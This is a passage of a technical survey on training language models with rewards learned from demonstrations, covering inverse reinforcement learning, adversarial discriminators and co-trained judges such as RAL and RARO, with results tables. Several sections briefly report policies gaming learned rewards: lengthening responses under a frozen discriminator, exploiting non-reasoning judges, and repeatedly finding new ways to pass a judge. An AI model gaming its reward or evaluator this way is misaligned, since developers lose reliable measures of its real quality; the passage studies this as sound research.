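- 35 points came from their effect on the rest of the answer, since a model that has just read a correction writes more carefully.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this reduction. The untrained Gemma already achieved roughly 31% with the same detector and its own corrections inserted. The trained policy made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not improve by saying less.

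Computing the probe rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000. Their main results don't compare the probes with SFT or with reinforcement learning on Gemini's grades, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by using the cheaper reward. Gemini also graded the final answers, so any systematic error in its fact-checking would affect both the training labels and the reported improvement.

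### Inverse reinforcement learning

With good examples only, the classical approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains why the demonstrator behaved as they did. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the objective in terms of costs. Written with a reward r, it is to maximise

(average of r over the demonstrations) − max over π of [average of r over π's outputs + H(π)] − ψ(r),

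where H is entropy and ψ is a penalty that limits which rewards are allowed. The second term is the best that any policy could do under r. A good r therefore gives the demonstrations a high score compared with what a policy trained on r would achieve.

Suppose 90% of the demonstrations give one answer and 10% give another. Ignoring ψ, a reward that scores both answers equally reaches −0.69 on this objective. The reward r = log p, where p is an answer's share of the demonstrations, reaches −0.33, so the objective rules out the constant reward.

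Solving the problem directly means training a policy for every candidate reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a cheaper method. For one choice of ψ, the policy that comes out of the whole procedure is the one that minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demonstrator, apart from an entropy term. This divergence adds up how far each of the two distributions is from their average. A developer can minimise it by alternating two steps:

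1. train a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs;
2. train the policy to produce outputs that the discriminator takes for demonstrations.

Generative adversarial networks, which produce images, use the same scheme. Some recent methods, such as the one in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), use a full language model as the discriminator and train it alongside the policy.

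### The optimal discriminator

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability of output y among good answers and π(y) its probability under the policy. The discriminator gives y a probability D(y) of being a reference answer. Trained on equal numbers of both kinds with the usual classification loss, it maximises, for each y,

p log D + π log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/D = π/(1 − D), so

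D = p / (p + π).

The discriminator's logit, log D − log(1 − D), is then log(p/π). It is positive for outputs that the policy produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often.

Researchers have used D, log D and the logit as rewards. All three rank outputs in the same order, so they make no difference when a developer only wants to pick the best of several samples. They do differ in training, as three possible answers show:

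| Answer | p | π | D | log D | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.99 | −0.01 | +4.60 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |

Answer A scores higher than B by 0.49 under D, 0.68 under log D and 4.60 under the logit. B scores higher than C by 0.49, 3.91 and 4.60 respectively. So log D mainly penalises outputs unlike the references and hardly separates the good ones. In a GRPO group with one rollout of each answer, D and the logit both give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, while log D gives +0.87, +0.53 and −1.40. Under log D, the policy therefore learns to produce more of B, even though it already produces B as often as it should.

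The choice of reward also determines which divergence the policy minimises, provided that the discriminator stays optimal as the policy changes. The average logit over the policy's outputs is −KL(π ‖ p), so using the logit as the reward minimises the reverse KL divergence, as *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) shows. Using D as the reward minimises the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, according to *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026). In the example above, the policy's average D is 0.26, and it would be 0.5 if the policy matched the references exactly.

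Damani and colleagues chose D because they multiply it by a verifier's score of 0 or 1. With log D, a correct answer would get a negative reward and a wrong one would get zero, so the policy would get more reward for wrong answers. D also stays between 0 and 1, whereas the logit can become extremely large for an output the policy almost never produces.

With a frozen discriminator and no KL penalty, the best policy always gives answer A, although only about half of the references do. Refitting the discriminator then lowers D to 0.33 for A and raises it to 1 for B and C, because the policy no longer produces them. Answer C now gets the full reward even though it is rare among the references, so a large policy update would overshoot again. Small, alternating updates to the policy and discriminator reduce the problem.

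A KL penalty can also prevent the collapse. If the developer trains the discriminator once against the starting policy π₀ and uses its logit as the reward, the best policy is proportional to π₀ · (p/π₀)^(1/β). At β = 1 this equals p, so in theory a single well-trained discriminator is enough. At β = 0.5, however, the best policy gives answer A 99% of the time. The match also requires accurate values of p/π₀ for every output, which a discriminator trained on a few thousand examples only approximates.

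### The choice of negatives

A discriminator learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. Suppose the reference answer is "Take two tablets a day with food" and the policy writes "Sure! You should take two tablets each day, with food." Both give the right dose, but if the policy often begins with "Sure!", the discriminator can tell them apart by that word alone. If the negative example is instead "Take four tablets a day with food", the style is the same and the discriminator has to use the number of tablets.

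| Positives | Negatives | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Samples from the initial model | Quality, but also the habits of two different writers |
| Reference answers | Samples from the model after SFT | Whatever SFT failed to imitate, often small habits |
| Samples from the model after SFT | Samples from the initial model | Whatever SFT changed |
| Reference answers | Corrupted reference answers | The kinds of error that the developer inserted |

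Sun and van der Schaar compare the first three options and argue for the third, because the same model wrote both sets, so differences between writers matter less. Under that option, the reference answers affect the reward only through SFT.

The optimal logit for the third option is log(π_SFT/π₀), where π_SFT is the model after SFT. A developer could compute that ratio from the two models' token probabilities without training a classifier. A trained classifier approximates the ratio, so it could do better than the direct calculation only through how it generalises from its samples.

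They tested the rewards on requests from a public dataset about harmlessness and helpfulness, with reference answers written by GPT-4. The policies were GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness. They did no reinforcement learning with the learned reward. Instead, they sampled many answers from the SFT model and returned the one with the highest reward. The third option worked best of the three. GPT-4 then compared the selected answers with those of two alternatives:

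| Task and comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, against SFT | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness, against a reward trained on preferences | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness, against SFT | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness, against a reward trained on preferences | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The learned reward clearly beat SFT and was about as good as one trained on preference data. But choosing among many samples takes far more computation per answer than SFT alone, and GPT-4 both set the standard for the answers and judged how well they met it. The study did not include a ground-truth reward because none exists for these tasks. It also leaves open whether a policy trained on this reward would improve or learn to exploit it.

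### Updating the reward and the policy in turn

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, retrain the reward against the policy's latest samples. They set the same outer problem as Benechehab and colleagues, maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under the best policy. With β = 1, that policy is π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y))/Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating the log-probability of a reference answer g with respect to the reward's parameters gives

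∇r(x, g) − (average of ∇r(x, y) over the best policy's outputs).

Each step therefore raises the reward of the reference and lowers the reward of the policy's current output. In practice, Zeng, Liu and colleagues pair each reference g with a policy sample y and minimise −log σ(r(x, g) − r(x, y)). This is the loss developers use for human preferences, with the reference always treated as the preferred answer. They then train the policy on the new reward, draw new samples from the policy and repeat.

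The first experiment was on summarising Reddit posts. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences wrote 10,000 reference summaries for a 1-billion-parameter policy, so human preferences shaped the references even though the method used none directly. After SFT, the small model won 24% of comparisons with the large one, and training with the learned reward raised this to 33%.

The second experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on the same kind of dialogues. It compared the paper's method with SPIN, which trains the policy directly on the same pairs, without a separate reward model.

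| Model | Average of six benchmarks | School mathematics | Chat quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 60.0 | 39.9 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, second round | 59.8 | 24.8 | 3.29 |
| Learned reward, second round | 62.8 | 41.2 | 6.60 |

The method improved on SFT in both experiments but was not compared with RLVR. SPIN had a chat score of 6.16 in its first round, so the table shows its performance after it had become unstable, not its best result.

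A separate test measured how often the reward model preferred the better of two answers. Accuracy rose from 37% to 80% on ordinary chat and from 74% to 88% on reasoning, but fell from 62% to 49% on safety, which is no better than guessing. A plausible reason is that ordinary dialogues contain few examples of when to refuse, so the training pairs didn't teach the reward model to score refusals highly.

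### Why demonstrations do not determine one reward

Adding a number c(x) to every reward for a prompt x changes neither the best policy nor the training loss. In the policy, the factor exp(c(x)) cancels against Z(x), and in the loss, c(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. GRPO also removes c(x) when it subtracts the group's mean reward. The added number is therefore harmless for training, but because of it, a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show which prompt the policy answered better.

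A more important ambiguity arises when the reference answers are correct and long while the policy's samples are wrong and short. A reward for correctness, a reward for length, or any mixture of the two then separates the sets perfectly. Only further examples, such as long, wrong answers, can distinguish between these rewards. Another ambiguity is that the formula D = p/(p + π) is undefined for outputs that neither the references nor the policy ever produce. The classifier still scores such outputs by extrapolating, and reinforcement learning may well move the policy towards them.

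Prasad and colleagues make a related argument for probes. A large reward model can fit limited data in many ways, some of which generalise badly. A small probe on existing activations can fit the data in fewer ways, though these won't necessarily generalise well.

In adversarial imitation, the final discriminator contains no information about quality if the policy matches the demonstrations exactly, because p then equals π and the optimal D is 0.5 for every output. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count Ho and Ermon's method as inverse reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to reuse the reward on another policy has to save the discriminator earlier in training or build the training sets differently.

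### Rewards for reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the classifier from relying on style by including both the policy's and the demonstrator's writing among the positives and among the negatives. Each demonstration contained written reasoning and a final answer. The positives were the demonstrations and any policy outputs with the same final answer. The negatives were policy outputs with a different final answer and corrupted demonstrations with changed numbers, flipped arithmetic signs or reasoning that led to a wrong option.

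The classifier gives each token a logit, and the reward is the average logit over the output. The dense version uses every token's logit, an interval version uses every fifteenth, and the sparse version uses only the last. The classifier first trains alone for 250 steps, then gets three updates for each GRPO update of the policy.

The table shows accuracy in percent on school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical examinations (MedReason). The learned reward is the sparse version, and the ground-truth reward checks the final answer.

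| Task and model | SFT | Learned reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
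| MedReason, Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The learned reward beat SFT in seven of the nine cases, and the ground-truth reward beat both in all nine. The gains over SFT were large only on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, the learned reward and SFT scored about the same on average, while the ground-truth reward led SFT by 3.6 points. Some of the GSM8K gain may be due to SFT making the model worse, as Wang, Wong and Belkin saw in a similar Qwen model. Fanconi and colleagues' table doesn't include scores from before training, which could rule this out.

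It is also debatable how far the method does without a verifier. Its labels use a comparison between an output's final answer and the demonstration's, which is the same check that a ground-truth reward makes on such tasks. When Fanconi and colleagues removed this comparison from the labels in an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 56% to 31%. Adding the corruptions to the comparison changed accuracy by at most 2 points, though it made the reward better at picking the best of several outputs. So most of the useful information came from the answer check, and a developer who can make that check gets better results by using it as the reward.

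The learned reward still has uses that an answer check does not. Selecting the highest-scoring of 16 sampled outputs beat random selection in 26 of 27 settings, usually by a few points. When the researchers inserted a single error into a correct solution, the sharpest fall in the token rewards was within seven tokens of the error in up to 86% of cases, against 56% by chance. But rewarding every token made training less stable. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B trained this way scored 38.4%, far below its score with SFT.

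### A reward over eight readable features

Restricting the classifier's input also limits what it can learn. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* introduces PARED, a method whose classifier takes only eight numbers for each response: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the shares of five topics, and the length. The classifier is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights that a developer can read. The reward is log D, where D is the classifier's output.

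Such a discriminator can only detect differences in the averages of those 44 quantities. When the averages match, it does best if it always outputs 0.5. PARED is therefore close to EBFT's feature matching, but it learns how much weight to give each difference, and a developer can see those weights.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and PARED fitted a separate discriminator for each audience. A language model then compared each policy's answers with those of the original model. The table gives win rates in percent without ties. "Direct scores" means reinforcement learning on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no demonstrations in the reward.

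| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 51.7 |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8 | 61.8 |
| SFT, then direct scores | 73.8 | 75.9 |

PARED alone did worse than SFT on Qwen, but adding it after SFT improved both models. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone did better than SFT on Qwen (64.6% against 57.9%), and it also did better on a second dataset with a single general audience (71.7% against 56.1%). The study did not test RLVR.

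The learned weights did 12 points better than direct scores on Qwen and 14 points worse on Gemma, so the evidence for learning the weights from demonstrations is mixed. Two of the eight features are quality judgements from a much larger model, so part of PARED's success may come from that model rather than from the demonstrations.

The readable weights helped explain why training failed when the researchers fitted the discriminator once and froze it. Its weights on length were positive, and during training from the SFT model, Qwen's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Qwen's win rate ended at 58.1%, well below SFT. By then, the frozen discriminator scored the policy's response above a demonstration in about 92% of random pairs. These scores were extrapolations, because the discriminator had not been fitted on responses like these. Refitting it during training kept responses near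 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate in the table. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even with a frozen discriminator.

### Style and correctness

Damani and colleagues give the most direct evidence on whether a discriminator can replace a verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to fix bugs in Python programs, using 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. One run used unit tests as the reward, another used only a discriminator that saw the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, and a third multiplied the two rewards. They kept retraining the discriminator as the policy changed.

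With the discriminator's reward alone, the policy learned to make small edits like those of human programmers, but its accuracy did not improve. SFT had much the same result. With the unit-test reward alone, accuracy rose, but the policy tended to rewrite whole programs. Multiplying the two rewards raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. On an arithmetic task written as code, the discriminator alone again did not meaningfully improve accuracy, while the combined reward raised it from 20% to 60%.

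This agrees with the 31% that Fanconi and colleagues found without answer matching. In both cases the labels recorded who had written a text, not whether it was right. A discriminator can tell that an edit is small by comparing the two programs, but to tell that it is correct, it would have to work out what the program does.

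## Judges trained alongside the policy

A judge can reward correctness only if it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues' discriminator was a copy of the same model as the policy, and its reward alone did not improve accuracy. Two other methods have come much closer to a ground-truth reward, although their judges receive only final answers. One uses a single language model as both policy and judge, while the other uses a separate judge up to 19 times as large as the policy.

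### The training loop

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* describes the version with a separate judge, which Bou and colleagues call Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy samples several rollouts for each prompt, each with some reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. A program removes the reasoning and passes the prompt and the final answer to the judge, which estimates the probability D that the answer is a reference answer.
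3. GRPO updates the policy with D as the reward and a KL penalty.
4. The judge trains on the policy's new answers and on the reference answers to the same prompts.

The judge produces a single token, A for a reference answer or B for one generated by the policy, and D is the probability it gives to A. Its loss is −log D on a reference answer and −log(1 − D) on a generated one. For example, if D is 0.8 for a reference answer and 0.3 for a generated one, the losses are 0.22 and 0.36.

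The judge never receives the policy's reasoning. The reference answers come without reasoning, so including it would immediately identify the policy's outputs. The reward therefore affects reasoning only through the answers that the reasoning leads to, as in RLVR. A rollout in the wrong format gets a reward of 0, and Bou and colleagues leave it out of the judge's training data to keep reasoning out of that data. If three rollouts have D = 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and a fourth is malformed, the four advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60.

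Bou and colleagues also remove some easy clues. For example, they put every abstract on a single line, and in a programming task they show the judge only the expression that solves the puzzle and whether the policy changed the test file. The judge's multiplication prompt describes reference answers as exact products, and its programming prompt lists the rules for a valid solution, so on these two tasks the judge learns from a description of correctness as well as from examples.

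The judge can also train on pairs. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers written by GPT-5. Their judge scores each text and trains with the same pairwise loss that Zeng, Liu and colleagues used. A 3-billion-parameter policy scored 48.9 on chat with this loss, compared with 47.9 with the classification loss and 47.5 with SFT. A score of 50 means that GPT-4o rated the policy's answers as highly as its own.

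### Keeping the judge and the policy in balance

The judge can become too accurate. If it recognises every generated answer, D is close to 0 for the whole group, and GRPO magnifies the tiny differences that remain, which may be noise. To prevent an uneven start, Chi and colleagues use a warm-up, one pass of SFT for the policy during which the judge also trains. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the full method scored 50.8. The score fell to 49.7 without the policy's warm-up and to 49.0 without the judge's, slightly below the 49.2 of SFT alone.

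Bou and colleagues use an update gate, which skips the judge's updates while a running average of its accuracy on new batches is above a threshold. The threshold was 0.90 for multiplication and 0.75 for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, the judge trains anyway, so that it doesn't fall too far behind the policy.

A judge trained only on the policy's current outputs can also forget how to detect earlier faults. Suppose the policy first invents facts, then switches to vague replies once the judge has learned to detect the inventions. The judge's new training data no longer includes invented facts, and the policy can eventually return to them. To prevent this, replay mixes old outputs into the judge's training data. The policy still trains only on new rollouts.

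Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested the effect of replay alone. They repeated Chi and colleagues' method with two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In half of the runs, they replaced half of each judge batch with comparisons from about the last 16 steps, keeping the amount of judge training the same. Replay raised the average chat score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the policy and which of three models did the scoring. Scores improved in all 24 combinations of policy, scorer and test set. The gain is small, since one point on this scale is roughly the difference between 7.0 and 7.3 out of 10 when the comparison answer gets 8. In one run of 748 updates, the judge's accuracy fell below chance once with replay, compared with six times without it.

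Their analysis shows why replay steadies the reward. With the pairwise loss, the optimal score is log(p/q) plus a constant for each prompt, where p is an answer's share among the references and q is its share among the judge's negative examples. Suppose 80% of references give answer A and 20% give B, while the current policy gives A only 20% of the time. A then scores 2.77 higher than B. If replay draws half of the negatives from earlier policies that gave A 50% of the time, q is 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01, so the reward reacts less to the latest policy. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels this change if a group contains only two different scores, so replay matters only when it changes the order or relative spacing of three or more scores.

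Old outputs also bias the reward. If the references and the current policy both split evenly between answers A and B, the reward should favor neither. But if half of the negatives come from earlier policies that gave A only 10% of the time, A scores 0.51 and B scores −0.34, which pushes the policy to give A more than half the time. Ma and colleagues limit this bias by discarding old comparisons quickly. They prove that replay reduces the error in the reward, assuming that the bias is smaller than the reduction in noise.

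The remaining stabiliser is an averaged judge. Bou and colleagues keep two copies of the judge, one that trains and one that computes rewards. After each update, the reward copy's weights move 0.5% of the way towards the training copy's. If the training copy changed suddenly and then stayed fixed, the reward copy would take about 138 updates to cover half the distance. They used the averaged judge only in their largest experiment, together with replay, so its separate effect is unknown.

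### RARO: one model in both roles

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use the same language model as policy and judge, with a different prompt for each role. Their method is called RARO, for Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization. The judge receives a question and two answers, one from the dataset and one from the policy, without being told which is which. It writes out some reasoning and then picks the better answer or declares a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the rewards were:

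| Verdict | Judge's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

The judge does best by declaring a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. Equally good rollouts then all get a reward of 0.6, which produces no update. If the judge couldn't declare a tie, it would have to choose between two equally good answers, and the policy would get a reward of 0 or 1 at random. After the first 150 steps, the judge declared a tie in about 70% of cases.

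The judge samples its reasoning before giving a verdict, so Cai and colleagues train it with GRPO instead of a classification loss. They put rollouts from the policy and the judge in the same batch, with adjustable weights, and drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Half of the judge's comparisons are new, and half come from a store of all past outputs.

They tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen 2.5 models. In Countdown, the model had to make 24 from four numbers, as in 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)), and GPT-5 supplied the reference answers. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems, from which they used only the final answers. For poetry, they took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also compared the policy's poems with the originals. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first two tasks and the win rate against the published poem for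 the third.

| Task and model | Before training | SFT | RARO | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | none |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none |

RARO outperformed supervised fine-tuning on every task. On Countdown, it improved on the untrained model by 94% as much as training with the ground-truth reward did, but on DeepMath by only 55–60% as much. This difference is consistent with how hard the answers are to check. Checking whether an expression equals 24 takes a little arithmetic, whereas checking the answer to a hard mathematics problem often means solving it.

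On tasks with short answers, the pairwise format also lets the judge act much like a verifier. If the two answers are the same, a tie is the obvious verdict, and the policy receives a reward of 0.6. If they differ, the judge has to work out which is the reference, and the policy receives 1 when the judge is wrong. A convincing mistake can therefore receive a higher reward than a correct answer. On average, matching the reference still gives a higher reward as long as mistakes win fewer than 60% of these comparisons, not counting ties. Two good poems will almost never be identical, so for poetry the judge has to assess quality.

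Cai and colleagues removed one component of RARO at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4% without replay, to 35.9% without the judge's reasoning and to 36.9% when the judge rated answers one at a time. Each of these changes removed most or all of RARO's lead over SFT. Without replay, the judge's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the judge ended up declaring a tie every time. Accuracy fell less without the tie option (to 38.6%) or with separate models for the policy and the judge (to 39.4%), and these smaller drops could be sampling error on a test set of 635 problems.

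The judge can also be used after training to choose among sampled answers. Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers per DeepMath problem and ran a knockout tournament in which the judge voted four times on each pair. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

RARO's training steps took 15% longer than RLVR's on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO needed more steps. On poetry, the rewards for both the policy and the judge oscillated during training, as did the quality of the poems, although the overall trend was upward.

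### RAL with the checkers withheld

Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks that have an exact check, which they used for evaluation but not for training. All models came from the Qwen3 family.

- In the multiplication task, the policy multiplied two four-digit numbers.
- In Countdown-Code, it edited a Python file so that an expression made from three or four given numbers equalled a target.
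- In the chemistry task, it converted SMILES strings, which describe molecules as text, into molecular formulas. For example, the string CCO stands for ethanol, whose formula is C2H6O.

The table gives each method's best score on 800 held-out examples. "Both" means the judge's probability multiplied by the ground-truth reward, with a judge the same size as the policy.

| Training | Multiplication, 0.6B policy | Countdown-Code, 1.7B policy | SMILES to formula, 8B policy |
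|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Ground-truth reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Both | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge of the policy's size | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, best judge | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |

With its best judge, RAL matched the ground-truth reward within the margin of error on the first two tasks and beat it on the third. The multiplication and chemistry scores are accuracies, while the Countdown-Code scores are average rewards, with 0.2 given for a readable but wrong submission. If every submission was readable, a score of 0.878 corresponds to about 85% solved, 0.858 to about 82%, and SFT's 0.449 to about 31%.

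The comparison favours RAL in that Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the baselines, reasoning that it has to learn its reward as it goes. On Countdown-Code, the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the ground-truth reward only by step 4,000. The results show that RAL can reach the level of a ground-truth reward, but not that it would win with equal training.

The chemistry result is harder to interpret. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge helps by ranking wrong answers, since a 0/1 reward produces no update when every rollout in a group is wrong. They found that RAL gave non-zero advantages in many more groups. But the combined reward, which gives every wrong answer 0 and so cannot rank them, also beat the ground-truth reward by 10 points. If correct formulas are always written the same way, the combined reward gives all correct rollouts for a prompt the same value, and after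 GRPO's division the advantages match those from the plain 0/1 reward. Two runs with nearly identical updates should not differ by 10 points because of the reward, so much of that gap may be variation between runs. Some of RAL's 14-point lead may be too.

### How could a judge learn to check arithmetic?

Bou and colleagues argue that the judge's criteria get deeper as the policy improves. For 4,321 × 5,678 = 24,534,638, a judge might first learn to reject answers with the wrong number of digits. Once the policy gets the length right, the judge might check the last digit instead, which must be 8 because 1 × 8 = 8. After that, only closer arithmetic separates the policy's answers from the references. Some measurements fit this account. The judge's scores were higher for answers with smaller errors, especially with larger judges, and its accuracy on multiplication fell towards 50% as the policy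 improved.

Another possible explanation is that the judge partly memorised the reference answers and acted as an exact-match check on the training prompts. The multiplication dataset had 20,000 prompts and each step used 128, so each prompt came up about 19 times in 3,000 steps. The policy would still learn multiplication from such a reward, because it has to produce the answers itself. The result would be just as useful to a developer, but it would be weaker evidence about prompts with many good answers, where memorising one isn't enough. Testing the judge on unseen prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

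### Why SFT fails on multiplication and wins on chemistry

The reference answers contain no reasoning, so SFT teaches the model to answer immediately. When the answer is a product, the model must write the leading digits first, even though they can depend on carries from all the later digits. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can work out partial products before it answers, and the reward reinforces working that helps. The SFT model got about 4 of the 800 test products right, which suggests that the 0.6-billion-parameter model can't do the multiplication without writing out intermediate steps.

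Working out a molecular formula from a SMILES string is mostly counting. Each atom in the string adds one to the count of its element, and the number of hydrogens attached to it depends mainly on its neighbours. In CCO, the three heavy atoms carry 3, 2 and 1 hydrogens, which gives H6. A language model can plausibly add up these counts without writing anything down, and about 18,000 examples were enough for SFT to reach 94.5%. SFT also trains on the right answer for every prompt, whereas reinforcement learning has to find it by sampling. Countdown-Code lies in between, because the model has to search for a suitable expression but can sometimes guess one.

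On chemistry, a developer who tried only the adversarial method would have trained a 32-billion-parameter judge and ended up with a model that scored 13 points lower than one trained with SFT.

### Judge size and training length

On all three tasks, RAL did better with a larger judge. On multiplication, RAL with the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter judges nearly matched training with the ground-truth reward after 2,000 steps and matched it by 3,000, while RAL with the 0.6-billion-parameter judge stayed at about 86%. On Countdown-Code, longer training helped only when the judge was large enough; policies with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse.

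Chi and colleagues found no such benefit. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion one lowered their 3-billion policy's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 14-billion judge barely changed the 7-billion policy's score (50.5 against 50.8). They attribute this to a loss of balance between the two models. Their method had no update gate, so a larger judge could more easily outpace the policy. The tasks also differ, since a more capable judge can find more mistakes in arithmetic but may only find more small habits of style in a chat between a user and an assistant.

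Judge size is not the only factor, even on arithmetic. An equal-sized judge led to a score well above SFT's in Bou and colleagues' experiments on Countdown-Code, but not in Damani and colleagues' experiments on their own version of the task. Damani and colleagues had deliberately included cheating in 10% of the demonstrations, and their judge received whole files rather than the expression alone.

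A judge that reasons may not need to be as large as one that doesn't. RARO stopped working without the judge's reasoning, while RAL's judges answer with a single token, and their larger size compensated for the lack of reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that did not reason exploited the judges' rewards, but policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters improved according to a much larger model. That improvement sped up sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps, so the policies may have found a way of writing that language-model judges in general score highly. No one has yet varied both size and reasoning in a judge trained alongside the policy.

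### Writing scientific abstracts

RAL's other experiments had no exact way to check the policy's answers. In one, an 8-billion-parameter policy had to write a plausible research abstract while a 14-billion-parameter judge trained alongside it. The prompt did not name a field, but all 5,000 references were biomedical, and the policy learned through the judge to write almost only biomedical abstracts. Their variety fell at first and then recovered, whereas a policy trained against a frozen judge ended up writing about nearly identical topics.

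The largest experiment used about 20,000 grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A 32-billion-parameter policy wrote an abstract from only a proposal's title. The judge had 235 billion parameters. Evaluators then received a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to pick the generated one. The evaluators were five language models and a group of people with, or working towards, a doctorate in a biomedical field. The table shows how often they mistakenly picked the real abstract, so 50% means they could not tell the difference.

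| Writer of the generated abstract | Language models fooled | People fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | at most 4% | 44% |
| Policy after SFT | 4% | not tested |
| Policy after RAL | 35% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |

The change is clear for the language models, which recognised almost every abstract before RAL and misjudged about a third afterwards. The human results are weaker evidence. People already misjudged 44% of the untrained policy's abstracts, and the rise to 55% could be chance, since the final figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. People spotted the three commercial models more easily than the untrained policy, so those models' low scores are weak evidence of RAL's value.

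Training was also unstable. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly dropped and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high. We would expect this if the policy kept finding new ways to pass and the judge kept learning to detect them without forgetting the old ones. How often the abstracts fooled other models also fluctuated, so the choice of checkpoint matters.

### Passing as real and being good

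When a prompt has only one right answer, an answer that passes as a reference is correct. Passing and being correct are less closely linked when a prompt has many good answers. Countdown puzzles often have several solutions, and the judge's accuracy on Countdown-Code stayed above chance throughout training. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been detecting differences between correct solutions. If so, it was lowering the reward of some correct expressions only because they looked unlike the references, which GPT-5.5 wrote.

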